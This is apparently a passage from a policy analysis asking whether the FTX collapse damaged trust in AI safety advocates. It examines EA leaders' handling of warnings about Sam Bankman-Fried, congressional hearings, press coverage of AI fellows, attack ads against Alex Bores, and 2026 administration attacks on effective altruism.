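Denying any connection to a scandal may not protect a reputation. Monga and John (2008) cite three earlier studies in which denials and refutations failed to stop the harm from bad publicity. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, advertising an apology after a recall can draw more attention to the problem. Similarly, an advocate who opens a meeting by disowning Bankman-Fried may be telling a staffer about a link she had never heard of.

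### Whether the distrust would be fair

Most of this research treats the bystanders as innocent. An official who trusts AI safety advocates less because of FTX may think that she has good grounds, and that the advocates are not quite bystanders. Her argument would go something like this:

1. Bankman-Fried was a leading member of the EA movement.
2. The movement's leaders had heard serious warnings about him and kept supporting him.
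3. So the movement is bad at judging people, or at reasoning about risk.
4. So its advice on AI deserves less trust.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because Bankman-Fried had close ties to the effective altruism movement. MacAskill met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was still a student, and persuaded him to earn to give. In 2017 Bankman-Fried launched Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. The former Alameda engineer Naia Bouscal recalls in TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, that the pitch to recruits was "This is an EA thing." Bankman-Fried also sat on the board of the centre's American branch until 2019.

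The best reply to those who judge the movement by Bankman-Fried is that the people who first stood up to him belonged to it too. According to Bouscal, so did almost everyone at Alameda in the early days. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and the other managers offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. He refused, and the four of them left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reports that Mac Aulay later said she resigned partly over "risk management and business ethics".

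The second premise depends heavily on TIME's reporting, which drew on documents and interviews with seven people, several of them anonymous. TIME reported that at least three people cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others also reportedly warned Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who later ran the Future Fund. Sources said that MacAskill and Beckstead repeatedly heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had lied, had refused to adopt normal business practices and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. In a document prepared for the 2018 confrontation, his colleagues accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers.

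MacAskill dismissed the concerns as "rumor", according to an email that TIME reviewed. In 2022, when Elon Musk asked him by text message whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, he answered "Very much so!" That year the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, roughly a fifth of the $160 million or more that the fund gave to the movement's causes, according to TIME. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

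Several facts count in the leaders' defence. Nobody who raised concerns says they warned of a specific crime, and none of them foresaw the fraud. Prosecutors date its start to 2019, so the managers who confronted Bankman-Fried in April 2018 could not have been describing it. A young company had split in two, each side blamed the other, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier quarrels at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Professional investors also trusted Bankman-Fried.

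But those investors had probably not heard from half his former staff. It is fair to criticize the leaders for continuing to recommend him, whether or not they could have foreseen a fraud. Someone unsure of his honesty could perhaps still take his money, but should not have answered "Very much so!" when asked to vouch for him.

How much this tells an official about the movement's judgement depends on how often sensible people would have made the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the movement's leaders are poor judges of people. Poor judges would keep backing a rich donor after warnings like these 80% of the time, and good judges 40% of the time, because quarrels in new companies are common and the money could do a lot of good. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are poor judges is now

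(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%.

If she thinks good judges would have made the mistake only 10% of the time, the answer is 77%. People who disagree about how damning the episode was may disagree only about how often good judges would have made that mistake.

The other half of the third premise, about risk, is weaker because the leaders' mistake was to worry too little, whereas critics of AI safety advocates usually accuse them of worrying too much. The premise is appealing because a movement that worries about unlikely catastrophes failed to see one coming from its own biggest name, but underrating the danger from a friend does not show a habit of exaggerating danger. The official's argument needs a common cause for both errors, such as wishful thinking. People who wanted their movement to be rich and important might trust a billionaire too easily, and might also talk themselves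 into believing that the fate of humanity depends on their work. That is possible, but the FTX affair is evidence only for the first of these effects.

Bankman-Fried's honesty has no bearing on whether claims about AI are true, such as the claim that a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. This is the usual objection to the last step, and it is logically correct. But a staffer who can't test the claim herself has to treat the reliability of the person making it as part of her evidence. Her best course is to ask an expert with no tie to the movement. If that expert agrees with the advocate, she can mostly disregard FTX.

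Some of the advice that AI safety advocates give officials rests on judgements of character rather than technical knowledge. An advocate may tell an official that the founders of an AI company are careful people who will keep their promises, or recommend someone to run a new testing agency. The movement's leaders badly misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried, whom they had known for years, so the official has reason to discount such advice, especially if the advocate's funders or friends have money in the company.

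She also has to ask whose judgement is in doubt. TIME's report concerns a few named leaders. She can't dismiss it as a problem in another part of the movement, because two of them mattered a great deal to AI safety. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Beckstead ran the Future Fund. But the report gives her almost no evidence about a mathematician whose grant came through a regrantor. It was reasonable to distrust the leaders' recommendations, but extending that distrust to everyone they had funded was mostly contagion.

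### What contagion should look like

If FTX did spread distrust to AI safety advocates, the harm should rise and fall with news coverage of the collapse. It should be worst in the months after November 2022, return around the trial in late 2023 and the sentencing in March 2024, and fade by about the end of 2025. Hostility that first appears when FTX is out of the news and a bill threatens somebody's business looks more like an opportunistic attack.

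The harm should also be uneven. Advocates who openly belong to EA should lose more standing than those who only took its money, and pandemic lobbyists should lose more than either, because Bankman-Fried's political operation was mostly about pandemics. Officials new to AI should react more strongly than those who already knew the people involved. If officials turn away from everyone who warns of catastrophe, including scientists with no ties to EA, they are probably rejecting the warning itself. If groups that lost FTX grants go quiet but recover as soon as they find another donor, the loss of funding explains their silence.

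Counts of hearings could reveal a collapse in the advocates' standing, but they could not rule out harm on the scale of the 13% fall that the Hollywood actors suffered. If EA-linked witnesses would normally appear at 40 hearings a year, a 13% fall would mean about five fewer, and chance alone can easily move a count of 40 by six from one year to the next.

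## What reporters and officials said from 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, three congressional committees held hearings on the collapse. Members talked mostly about how to regulate crypto, although the hearings were also a chance for any member who thought that effective altruism had encouraged the fraud, or that FTX's money had tainted AI research, to say so.

### The FTX hearings

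The Senate Agriculture Committee held the first hearing, on 1 December, because it oversees commodity markets and Bitcoin counts as a commodity. The only witness was Rostin Behnam, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal market regulator. The official transcript, the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2024), begins with statements by Debbie Stabenow, the Democratic chairwoman, and John Boozman, the senior Republican. Neither statement mentioned effective altruism or AI. Tiber Creek Group's *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2022), a summary of the same hearing, lists six topics, including FTX itself, illicit finance and financial stability, but not effective altruism or AI.

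The House hearing followed on 13 December. The House Financial Services Committee's staff memo, *Investigating the Collapse of FTX, Part I* (2022), lists one witness, John Ray, who had taken over FTX to steer it through bankruptcy. The committee had also hoped to question Bankman-Fried, but the Bahamian authorities arrested him the day before. His absence left members without the one witness who could have explained why he was paying for AI research. Ray was there to explain the state of the company, and members mainly asked him where the money had gone.

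*Livetweets of the December 13, 2022 House Financial Services Committee hearing* (White, 2022) gives a running account of the questions. Nobody in it mentions effective altruism, even when several members discuss Bankman-Fried's character and way of life. Al Green, a Texas Democrat, pointed to his academic background and asked whether the whole affair could be "one big mistake". Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, described a "gazillionaire" who lived "in some condo with a bunch of young people".

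A day later the Senate Banking Committee heard from a law professor, an investor FTX had paid to promote it, a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, and an actor writing a book about crypto fraud. The committee's transcript, *Crypto Crash* (2023), shows that none of the four mentioned effective altruism or AI in an opening statement, and neither did the first four senators to ask questions. *SBC Crypto Crash Hearing* (2022), a summary by the securities industry trade body SIFMA, gives as its main point that senators of both parties wanted regulation but disagreed about what kind and how much.

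### Whom members of Congress blamed

Guilt by association was nevertheless one of the main subjects of the hearings. The bystander in question was the crypto industry.

The crypto industry's defenders argued that one man's crimes were not evidence against everyone else in the business. Patrick McHenry, the Republican about to take over the House committee, wanted to separate "the bad actions of an individual" from the good the industry had done. Senator Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the banking committee, said that "the code committed no crime". He recalled a brokerage that had collapsed after misusing its customers' dollars, and pointed out that nobody had blamed the dollar. Kevin O'Leary, the investor, made the same point about Enron and the energy markets.

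Others thought the rest of the industry deserved suspicion too. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, feared that his colleagues would see Bankman-Fried as one snake in a crypto Garden of Eden. In his view, "crypto is a garden of snakes". In the Senate, Sherrod Brown, the banking committee's chairman, asked all four witnesses whether other crypto firms behaved as badly as FTX had. The law professor, Hilary Allen, said yes. O'Leary said yes for the unregulated ones, the Cato researcher said "most likely", and the actor, Ben McKenzie Schenkkan, called such behavior "endemic". Suspicion went first to companies in the same business as FTX, which is consistent with the research on brand scandals.

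Lawmakers also blamed people who had vouched for FTX or should have supervised it. Brown said "shame on them" of the venture capitalists who had missed the warning signs. Senator Robert Menendez complained about the celebrities FTX had paid for endorsements. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, asked Ray about a ratings firm that had given FTX a better governance score than Exxon Mobil, and Ray answered, "I'd get my money back." SIFMA's *HFSC FTX Hearing* (2022) reports that members of both parties accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the other main market regulator, of failing to protect consumers.

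None of these targets had simply received a gift from Bankman-Fried. If officials judged effective altruists in the same way, they would have blamed MacAskill for vouching for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, but not a student for taking a summer grant. Members of Congress may also have had a self-interested reason to leave recipients alone. White identifies seven of the members who spoke at the House hearing as recipients of money from Bankman-Fried, FTX or people linked to them. A member who attacked researchers for taking FTX grants could have expected questions about their own campaign's funding. Sherman did, however, ask Ray for evidence of loans that had paid for disguised campaign contributions, and Ray agreed to provide it.

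### A bill that Bankman-Fried had supported

Members of Congress argued over whether Bankman-Fried's support should count against the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Stabenow and Boozman had introduced in August 2022. The bill would have let the CFTC regulate trading in Bitcoin and similar assets. The CFTC could already punish fraud in those markets, but it could not write rules for them.

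Sherman told his colleagues, "don't trash Mr. Bankman-Fried and then pass his bill!" Allen urged senators not to adopt the kind of legislation Bankman-Fried had endorsed, for a reason that did not depend on his endorsement. She said crypto firms would be able to certify their own assets, so they could go on creating them without limit.

The bill's sponsors continued to support it. Stabenow said that the bill would have made FTX's conduct illegal. To suggest that it would have stopped the fraud, she pointed to LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX owned and the CFTC already supervised, where customers' money was safe. Boozman said that he and his staff had held at least 240 meetings that year with a wide range of interested parties, implying that the bill was not only Bankman-Fried's idea.

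An AI safety advocate with an old FTX grant could answer much as Boozman did, by showing that people with no tie to Bankman-Fried had reached the same view. The advocate's job would be easier in one respect, because Bankman-Fried wanted the CFTC to regulate his own industry and so had an obvious motive for backing the bill. It is harder to see what an exchange would gain from tests of dangerous AI models, though FTX did own Anthropic shares. But Stabenow and Boozman had spent months on their bill and had every reason to defend it. A staffer who hasn't yet decided whether to meet an AI safety group has no such stake and can easily decline.

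### What the silence is worth

According to White, one member, Jake Auchincloss, praised AI at the House hearing. Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat and a supporter of crypto, said that his patience with the industry's enthusiasts was "wearing thin". He recalled that an investment firm had once named five technologies of the future: DNA sequencing, artificial intelligence, robotics, energy storage and blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The first four had already changed his constituents' lives, he said, while blockchain had produced white papers and podcasts. His remarks don't show what he thought of AI safety advocates, but he evidently did not think that the FTX affair had discredited the whole subject of AI.

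The fact that effective altruism didn't come up is weak evidence of what members thought about it. These committees deal with finance and commodities, each member had little time, and the witnesses were there to talk about crypto. A member who knew about the Future Fund and thought worse of its grantees might still have used the time to ask about missing deposits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each member who held FTX's money against AI safety advocates had a one in five chance of saying so at a hearing. If three members felt that way, the chance that none would speak up is 0.8³, or about 51%. If 20 did, it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. On these numbers, silence is strong evidence that much of Congress had not made the connection in December 2022, but it can't rule out that a few members had. The actual evidence is weaker than this, because White was posting highlights and could have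 left out a passing remark.

The hearings also came early. For a senator who first met an AI safety advocate in the summer of 2023, the link to FTX could not have mattered before then, and by then no committee was asking about it.

### Fellows in congressional offices

By late 2023, reporters had become interested in who was paying for advice on AI in Washington. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* describes a series by Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico. He investigated networks of nonprofits tied to AI safety and effective altruism, particularly their funding from Open Philanthropy.

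His best-known report, from October 2023, was about fellows, whom an outside organisation pays to work in a government office or think tank. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that retold the story, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked in important congressional offices and others in federal agencies and think tanks. For the imagined staffer, this would mean that the movement's largest funder pays the colleague at the next desk, who helps brief the senator on AI.

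Horizon's money did not come from FTX. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023. Both nonprofits are run by Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife. Anyone who distrusted a Horizon fellow because of Bankman-Fried would therefore have had to base that distrust on the effective altruism movement as a whole, since Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist and Moskovitz, who pays the fellow, is one too.

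Critics had a simpler worry about conflicts of interest. Someone whose salary comes from people close to an AI company may go easy on that company when helping to write its rules. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, introduced the Politico report as a revelation about an organisation backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and with ties to leading AI companies, including OpenAI.

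*Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, says the Politico report also suggested that the fellows might care about long-term risks that aren't important now. The writer thought the report made the funder and the movement seem to be "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy". The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy in the first sentence of its report as "left-wing" and "billionaire-backed", which alone might be enough to make a Republican office distrust the funder.

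These complaints don't fit together very well. One is that the fellows are there to protect AI companies, in which case their talk of catastrophe may be a way to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The other is that they sincerely believe in the catastrophe and will neglect more immediate problems. A critic could hold either view, or both about different fellows. Both complaints would apply even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

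Politico's other reporting supports this reading. On 3 December 2023 it reported that large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft were funding key congressional staff in the AI debate. Those companies had nothing to do with effective altruism's troubles, yet their fellows drew the same kind of scrutiny, so outside money in a congressional office was enough to attract coverage.

Some people in the movement accepted part of the criticism. One commenter on the forum post thought there was "a conversation to be had" about funders who try to make AI safer by working inside the companies. The commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She had written that many of the movement's institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing influence. An official who heard this from Elmore, who worries about AI at least as much as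 the funders do, would have a reason unrelated to Bankman-Fried to discount the funders' advice.

### FTX as background to the story

FTX may still have mattered indirectly, by making effective altruism notorious enough to write about. Politico advertised a podcast episode on the "effective altruists" who were "pouring millions of dollars into Washington", and promised to discuss the motives and ethics of one of the movement's biggest players in the city. Politico might not have examined the movement's ethics in this way if effective altruism had been known only for buying mosquito nets.

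The timing of Politico's report on the fellows is consistent with two explanations. It came out during Bankman-Fried's trial, when contagion from FTX should have increased again. But President Biden issued a large executive order on AI the same month, so reporters would have been asking who was advising the government on AI anyway.

Articles about effective altruism and AI kept mentioning Sam Bankman-Fried. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive in November 2023, weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, the Wall Street Journal wrote that the crisis had "delivered another blow to the movement". Semafor called his downfall the first blow. Bloomberg named him among the big figures in Silicon Valley who had taken up AI safety. A staffer who had never heard of the Future Fund in 2022 could easily have known by the end of 2023 that the convicted founder of FTX had cared about AI.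 The clearest effect of the coverage was probably to make this link better known, which is a condition for contagion but doesn't show that anyone trusted the advocates less.

One essay in Wired, written while the FTX scandal was still fresh, accused effective altruism of pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. It noted that the movement was facing scrutiny over Bankman-Fried, then complained that people had paid less attention to its influence on AI research, which the writer believed was helping to spread harmful systems. The scandal gave the writer an occasion for the essay and perhaps more receptive readers, but the case against the movement's AI work did not depend on FTX.

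By contrast, the earlier argument that leaders who ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried are poor judges, and so deserve less trust on AI, depends on FTX. If an official had made that argument publicly between 2022 and 2024, it would be strong evidence that the scandal had damaged the advocates. Sherman came close, but he was talking about a crypto bill.

### What a critical quotation can prove

Most of these statements came from reporters and other critics. Officials may have agreed, but news stories about suspicion don't show how many officials were suspicious.

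On 26 December 2023, Politico reported that Congress had warned a science agency over an AI grant to a "tech-linked" think tank. A warning is stronger evidence than a complaint because it can change how an agency spends its money. But "tech-linked" comes from Politico's headline, and lawmakers may have objected to the way the agency awarded the grant without caring who else funded the think tank. A reporter who had spent months covering the funding network would naturally mention it in the headline.

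Reporters also look for conflict, because few people want to read about a fellow who got on well with the rest of the office. A reporter who needs one critic for a story might call 30 congressional staffers. If 10% of staffers distrust the fellows, the chance of finding at least one critic is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If half of them do, it is practically certain. The article could look the same in either case, so quoting a critic barely helps readers tell whether a small minority or half of staffers distrust the fellows. Knowing how many people the reporter called and what the others said would help much more, but news stories rarely include that.

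Anonymous quotations make this worse. Reporters often let congressional staff speak anonymously because a staffer who publicly criticises a colleague or a donor may lose her job. Readers then can't tell whether the critic runs the committee's AI work or has a junior role, whether she works for a member who is close to the technology companies, whether she wanted the fellow's job herself, or whether two articles are quoting the same person. But anonymity may be the only way to get an honest answer to an embarrassing question. Few staffers would say on the record that they had stopped inviting a group because of who funded it, particularly if their boss had once taken money from the same man.

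An anonymous remark can therefore show that a kind of suspicion existed, but it is weak evidence of how common it was. To show that FTX's collapse damaged trust in AI safety advocates, the speaker would also have to give FTX as the reason, since someone might say "I don't trust these people" because they think the advocates work for OpenAI.

### A congressman who changed his mind

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, publicly explained why he had become less receptive to warnings about AI. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and called for regulation to prevent several frightening scenarios. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House AI task force and no longer believed that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI, according to a Politico article quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

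Lieu said that perhaps people should be scared of frontier models, but that fear was not enough to legislate on. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he told Politico. His doubt was about the advocates' argument and not about who was making it, since a computer scientist with no funding from effective altruists would have had to meet the same demand.

The order of events also makes FTX an unlikely cause. Lieu was alarmed in 2023, after the exchange had failed, and became sceptical the following year. If the collapse had put him off people who warn about AI, it would most naturally have done so in early 2023. He could have learned of the link to Bankman-Fried later, from coverage of the trial or of OpenAI, but nothing in his explanation suggests that he did.

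Meanwhile, IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against the advocates' influence, joined by Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The advocates had been among the first to reach many offices, but now wealthy opponents could visit the same offices and ask what exactly the danger was. Lieu found that question fair, and his answer suggests that advocates who lost ground in 2024 may have lost it because policymakers were now hearing from the other side, rather than because of the movement's bad name.

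## What officials and campaigns said in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI executives and investors, released its first attack ad, which included Sam Bankman-Fried. Three years after FTX failed, at least one well-funded opponent of AI safety advocates still thought mentioning him was worth the money. The Trump administration attacked AI safety advocates much more loudly in 2026 but rarely mentioned him.

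### The ads against Alex Bores

Leading the Future aimed the ad at Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI companies disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The group's backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had already joined the lobbying campaign against the advocates. Bores said in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that the group's founders had publicly stated that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

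The ad was mostly about who should regulate AI. The group complained of "Albany bureaucrats" and a patchwork of state rules, then added that the candidate is "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, which relays a Washington Post report. CNN's Hadas Gold described the same ad in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* without mentioning Bankman-Fried.

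Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* that the group's affiliate Think Big PAC sent voters leaflets in March 2026 alleging that Bankman-Fried's associates had supported Bores's campaign. By June the group was citing Bores's support from tech billionaires, including Bankman-Fried, in its ads and asking, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

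Bankman-Fried's super PAC did spend $100,000 to support Bores when he first ran for the Assembly in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). But Bores may not have asked for the help, and he had not yet written any law on AI. The ad's phrase "He's backed by" also suggests the support was continuing, though a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two years before the ad ran.

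The $100,000 was also tiny compared with other spending on the race. Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against Bores, and groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million for him, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). By June, Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, was complaining mainly about that newer money, which was about a hundred times the $100,000. He said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups" it funds were trying to send Bores to Congress, a charge that doesn't depend on FTX.

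Grigera Naón reports that Leading the Future shares operational leadership with Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. So some of crypto's political operatives were inviting voters to judge an AI regulator by Bankman-Fried, even though the industry's defenders had asked Congress in December 2022 not to judge everyone in crypto by him.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. It is hard to say what the Bankman-Fried line contributed, because Bores faced other attacks and his supporters also spent millions. Think Big had attacked him over his old job at Palantir, a data analytics company, even though a Palantir co-founder was one of the network's own donors. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the effective altruism movement's forum, complains that the network spent millions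 accusing him of secretly working for the AI industry. The technology lobbyist Adam Kovacevich told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call any of the AI groups' strategies a success or a failure.

The ads show that campaign professionals expected the name to hurt. Grigera Naón writes that the group's leaders had said they would run whatever campaign proved most effective. But their expectation was about Democratic voters in Manhattan, and a voter who is put off by a convicted fraudster may never have heard of effective altruism.

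Bores argued that if the spending worked, politicians everywhere would avoid the subject of AI, and he said that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to do so. A legislator who trusts AI safety advocates completely might still hesitate to sponsor their bill if an opponent is likely to search her past donors. FTX money is only part of that risk, because the same opponent could also use Palantir or Anthropic against her.

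This use of Bankman-Fried seems to have occurred in only one district. Leading the Future had intervened in nearly 30 races by June, and no known advertisement in the others names him. The Los Angeles Times found that the AI-funded groups on both sides mostly avoided mentioning AI. Leading the Future's first ad in Texas praised a Republican lawyer as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned investment in American technology. The group had no AI safety law to discredit in that race, so it had no reason to bring up who had once funded such a law's supporters.

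### From a contract dispute to a slogan

A dispute over a military contract led the Trump administration to take up the subject of effective altruism. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that could operate without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum, with a $200 million contract at stake, according to The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

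Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the label on CNBC in March, saying that Anthropic's models would "pollute" the supply chain because the company had built a "different policy preference" into them (The Decoder, *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*). Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that Hegseth blamed effective altruism by name and accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Forlini gives no date for the remark, but the complaint about the military fits this dispute.

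Commentators who took the department's side weren't short of tainted money to point to, either. The Dossier attacked Anthropic for accepting investment from Qatar.

The quarrel became a public campaign in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Several of his rivals broadly agreed, but Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia on 14 September that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax.

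The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting, and promised that the United States would keep dominating AI. On 15 September Michael said on Fox News that the push for a slowdown "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The department reposted the clip with a caption calling effective altruism dangerous. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be his AI czar, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation that could hold America back. By 17 September Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) had described effective altruists as the campaign's chosen enemy in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

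Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and a Trump ally, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, an explainer by Yáñez-Richards (2026) for the Spanish news agency EFE.

None of these men mentioned FTX in the words that reporters quoted, but the reporters brought it up themselves. Scribner included Bankman-Fried in a paragraph of background, Yáñez-Richards wrote that his conviction had been a hard blow to the movement's image, and AFP's *Effective Altruism* added that he was an early investor in Anthropic. Someone who read about Sacks's charge would probably read about Bankman-Fried a few lines later, so the officials may have gained from the scandal without having to mention it.

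If FTX had been a main reason for their distrust, they could easily have brought it up, because Bankman-Fried had gone to the Supreme Court only five days before Michael's interview. They may have thought an old fraud would distract from their argument about China and growth, and Republicans may also have been careful because Bankman-Fried's deputy Ryan Salame had given mostly to their side, but both explanations are guesses.

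Forlini offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on FTX, for why effective altruism made a good target. In a 2024 survey run on the movement's forum, 70% of members leaned left, and most were white, male and young. Some have argued for open borders. An administration that wanted to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation could point to a small group its voters were unlikely to warm to.

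### The memo

The most detailed attack came in a memo that wasn't meant for the public. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 24 September that the memo had begun to circulate inside the White House that week. A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which suggests more official standing than it had. Nobody has shown that the White House asked for it or adopted it.

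The adviser presented the memo as opposition research. It accuses effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and "possible machine minds over Americans". The shrimp reference is to the movement's interest in animal welfare, including whether shrimp are conscious. The reference to future people is to longtermism, and the one to machine minds is to debates about whether AI systems could ever deserve moral concern.

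A second list, designed to alarm conservatives, includes abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds. The adviser doesn't directly tie any of these to Amodei, but names him as one of the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also names his sister Daniela and mentions that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led a philanthropy. All of this appears in the memo under the heading "The Anthropic knot".

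Bankman-Fried is also in the memo, but Curi and Caputo say the adviser made sure to mention him without linking him to the shrimp, the foreigners or any of the other charges.

This is probably the best evidence of how much FTX mattered to Trump's circle in 2026. Opposition researchers look for whatever will do the most damage, and this one was writing with Trump in mind. Yet the adviser built the case on shrimp and foreigners rather than on one of the largest frauds in American history. The adviser may have thought the fraud so well known that naming it was enough, and even a bare mention can leave readers feeling that these people are crooks.

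The same report gives a rare account of the reasons behind an official decision about access. Months earlier, people at Anthropic had asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it because, as one senior official put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Another source, close to the administration, called Amodei the embodiment of a "globalist approach to innovation". Both spoke anonymously, and neither gave FTX as a reason.

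### How many of the attacks rest on FTX

The table lists the attacks made from January 2025 to September 2026 on AI safety advocates, or on a movement, company or candidate that the speaker connected with their cause. It includes only speakers who belonged to the administration, were allies of it, or ran election advertising, so it leaves out journalists and other commentators. It also leaves out anonymous remarks, because the press had to report each charge from a public statement or a document.

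| Date | Speaker | Target | Main charge | FTX or Bankman-Fried named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Leading the Future, first ad | Bores | Wants state officials to regulate AI | Yes, as a further charge |
| By March 2026 | Think Big PAC, ads | Bores | Used to work for Palantir | No |
| March 2026 | Think Big PAC, leaflets | Bores | Has support from Bankman-Fried's associates | Yes, as the main charge |
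| March 2026 | Michael, on CNBC | Anthropic | Its built-in values "pollute" the supply chain | No |
| 2026, day not given | Hegseth | Effective altruism | Tries to strong-arm the military | No |
| June 2026 | Leading the Future, ads | Bores | Has tech billionaires behind him | Yes, as one example |
| June 2026 | Vlasto | Bores | Has Anthropic's money behind him | No |
| September 2026 | Trump | AI "doomers" | Their fears are a hoax | No |
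| September 2026 | Defense Department, on X | Effective altruism | Opposed to Americanism | No |
| 15 September 2026 | Michael, on Fox News | Effective altruism | A "dystopian" ideology | No |
| Reported 15 September 2026 | Sacks | EA-linked organisations | A "Doomer Industrial Complex" | No |
| Reported 24 September 2026 | Adviser's memo | Amodei and effective altruism | Puts shrimp, foreigners, future people and machines first | Yes, but not tied to the charges |
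| Reported 27 September 2026 | Sankar | AI safety | Resembles Marxism-Leninism | No |

Four of the 13 items name Bankman-Fried. Only three use him as part of their argument, and all three come from one network of committees attacking one candidate. The fourth is one of the eight items from the administration and its allies, and its argument does not depend on him.

The numbers are small, and the last column depends on what reporters chose to quote. Michael may have mentioned FTX in a part of the interview that nobody wrote up. On the other hand, a search for attacks that involve FTX will find those more easily than others, so their true share could well be lower. The table has nothing from before December 2025, and it would not show an official who held FTX against the advocates in early 2025 but kept quiet about it.

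The administration's hostility grew in 2026, first after Anthropic refused the military's terms and again after Amodei asked for a slowdown. Contagion from FTX should have been fading by the end of 2025. Both times, officials were responding within weeks to something the advocates' side had just done. This timing fits opportunistic attack, although most of the attackers did not use FTX against the advocates.

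### Where Congress followed the money

No known letter from a member of Congress in 2025 or 2026 holds FTX against AI safety advocates. Public letters usually get some press coverage, but many letters from congressional offices go unreported, so one could exist.

The closest example is a letter of 22 September 2026 from two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar. They asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to look into whether charities with ties to China had paid for campaigns against American data centers, which run AI systems. According to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), the letter describes $278 million that a network tied to a billionaire in Shanghai moved into American advocacy groups. As RedState reports it, the letter names neither effective altruism nor FTX.

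Smith and Moolenaar asked who paid for opposition to the AI industry and whether the donors had hidden themselves. A member of Congress worried about FTX money would ask the same questions, but Smith and Moolenaar suspected China. They wrote in the same week that the memo was circulating in the White House.

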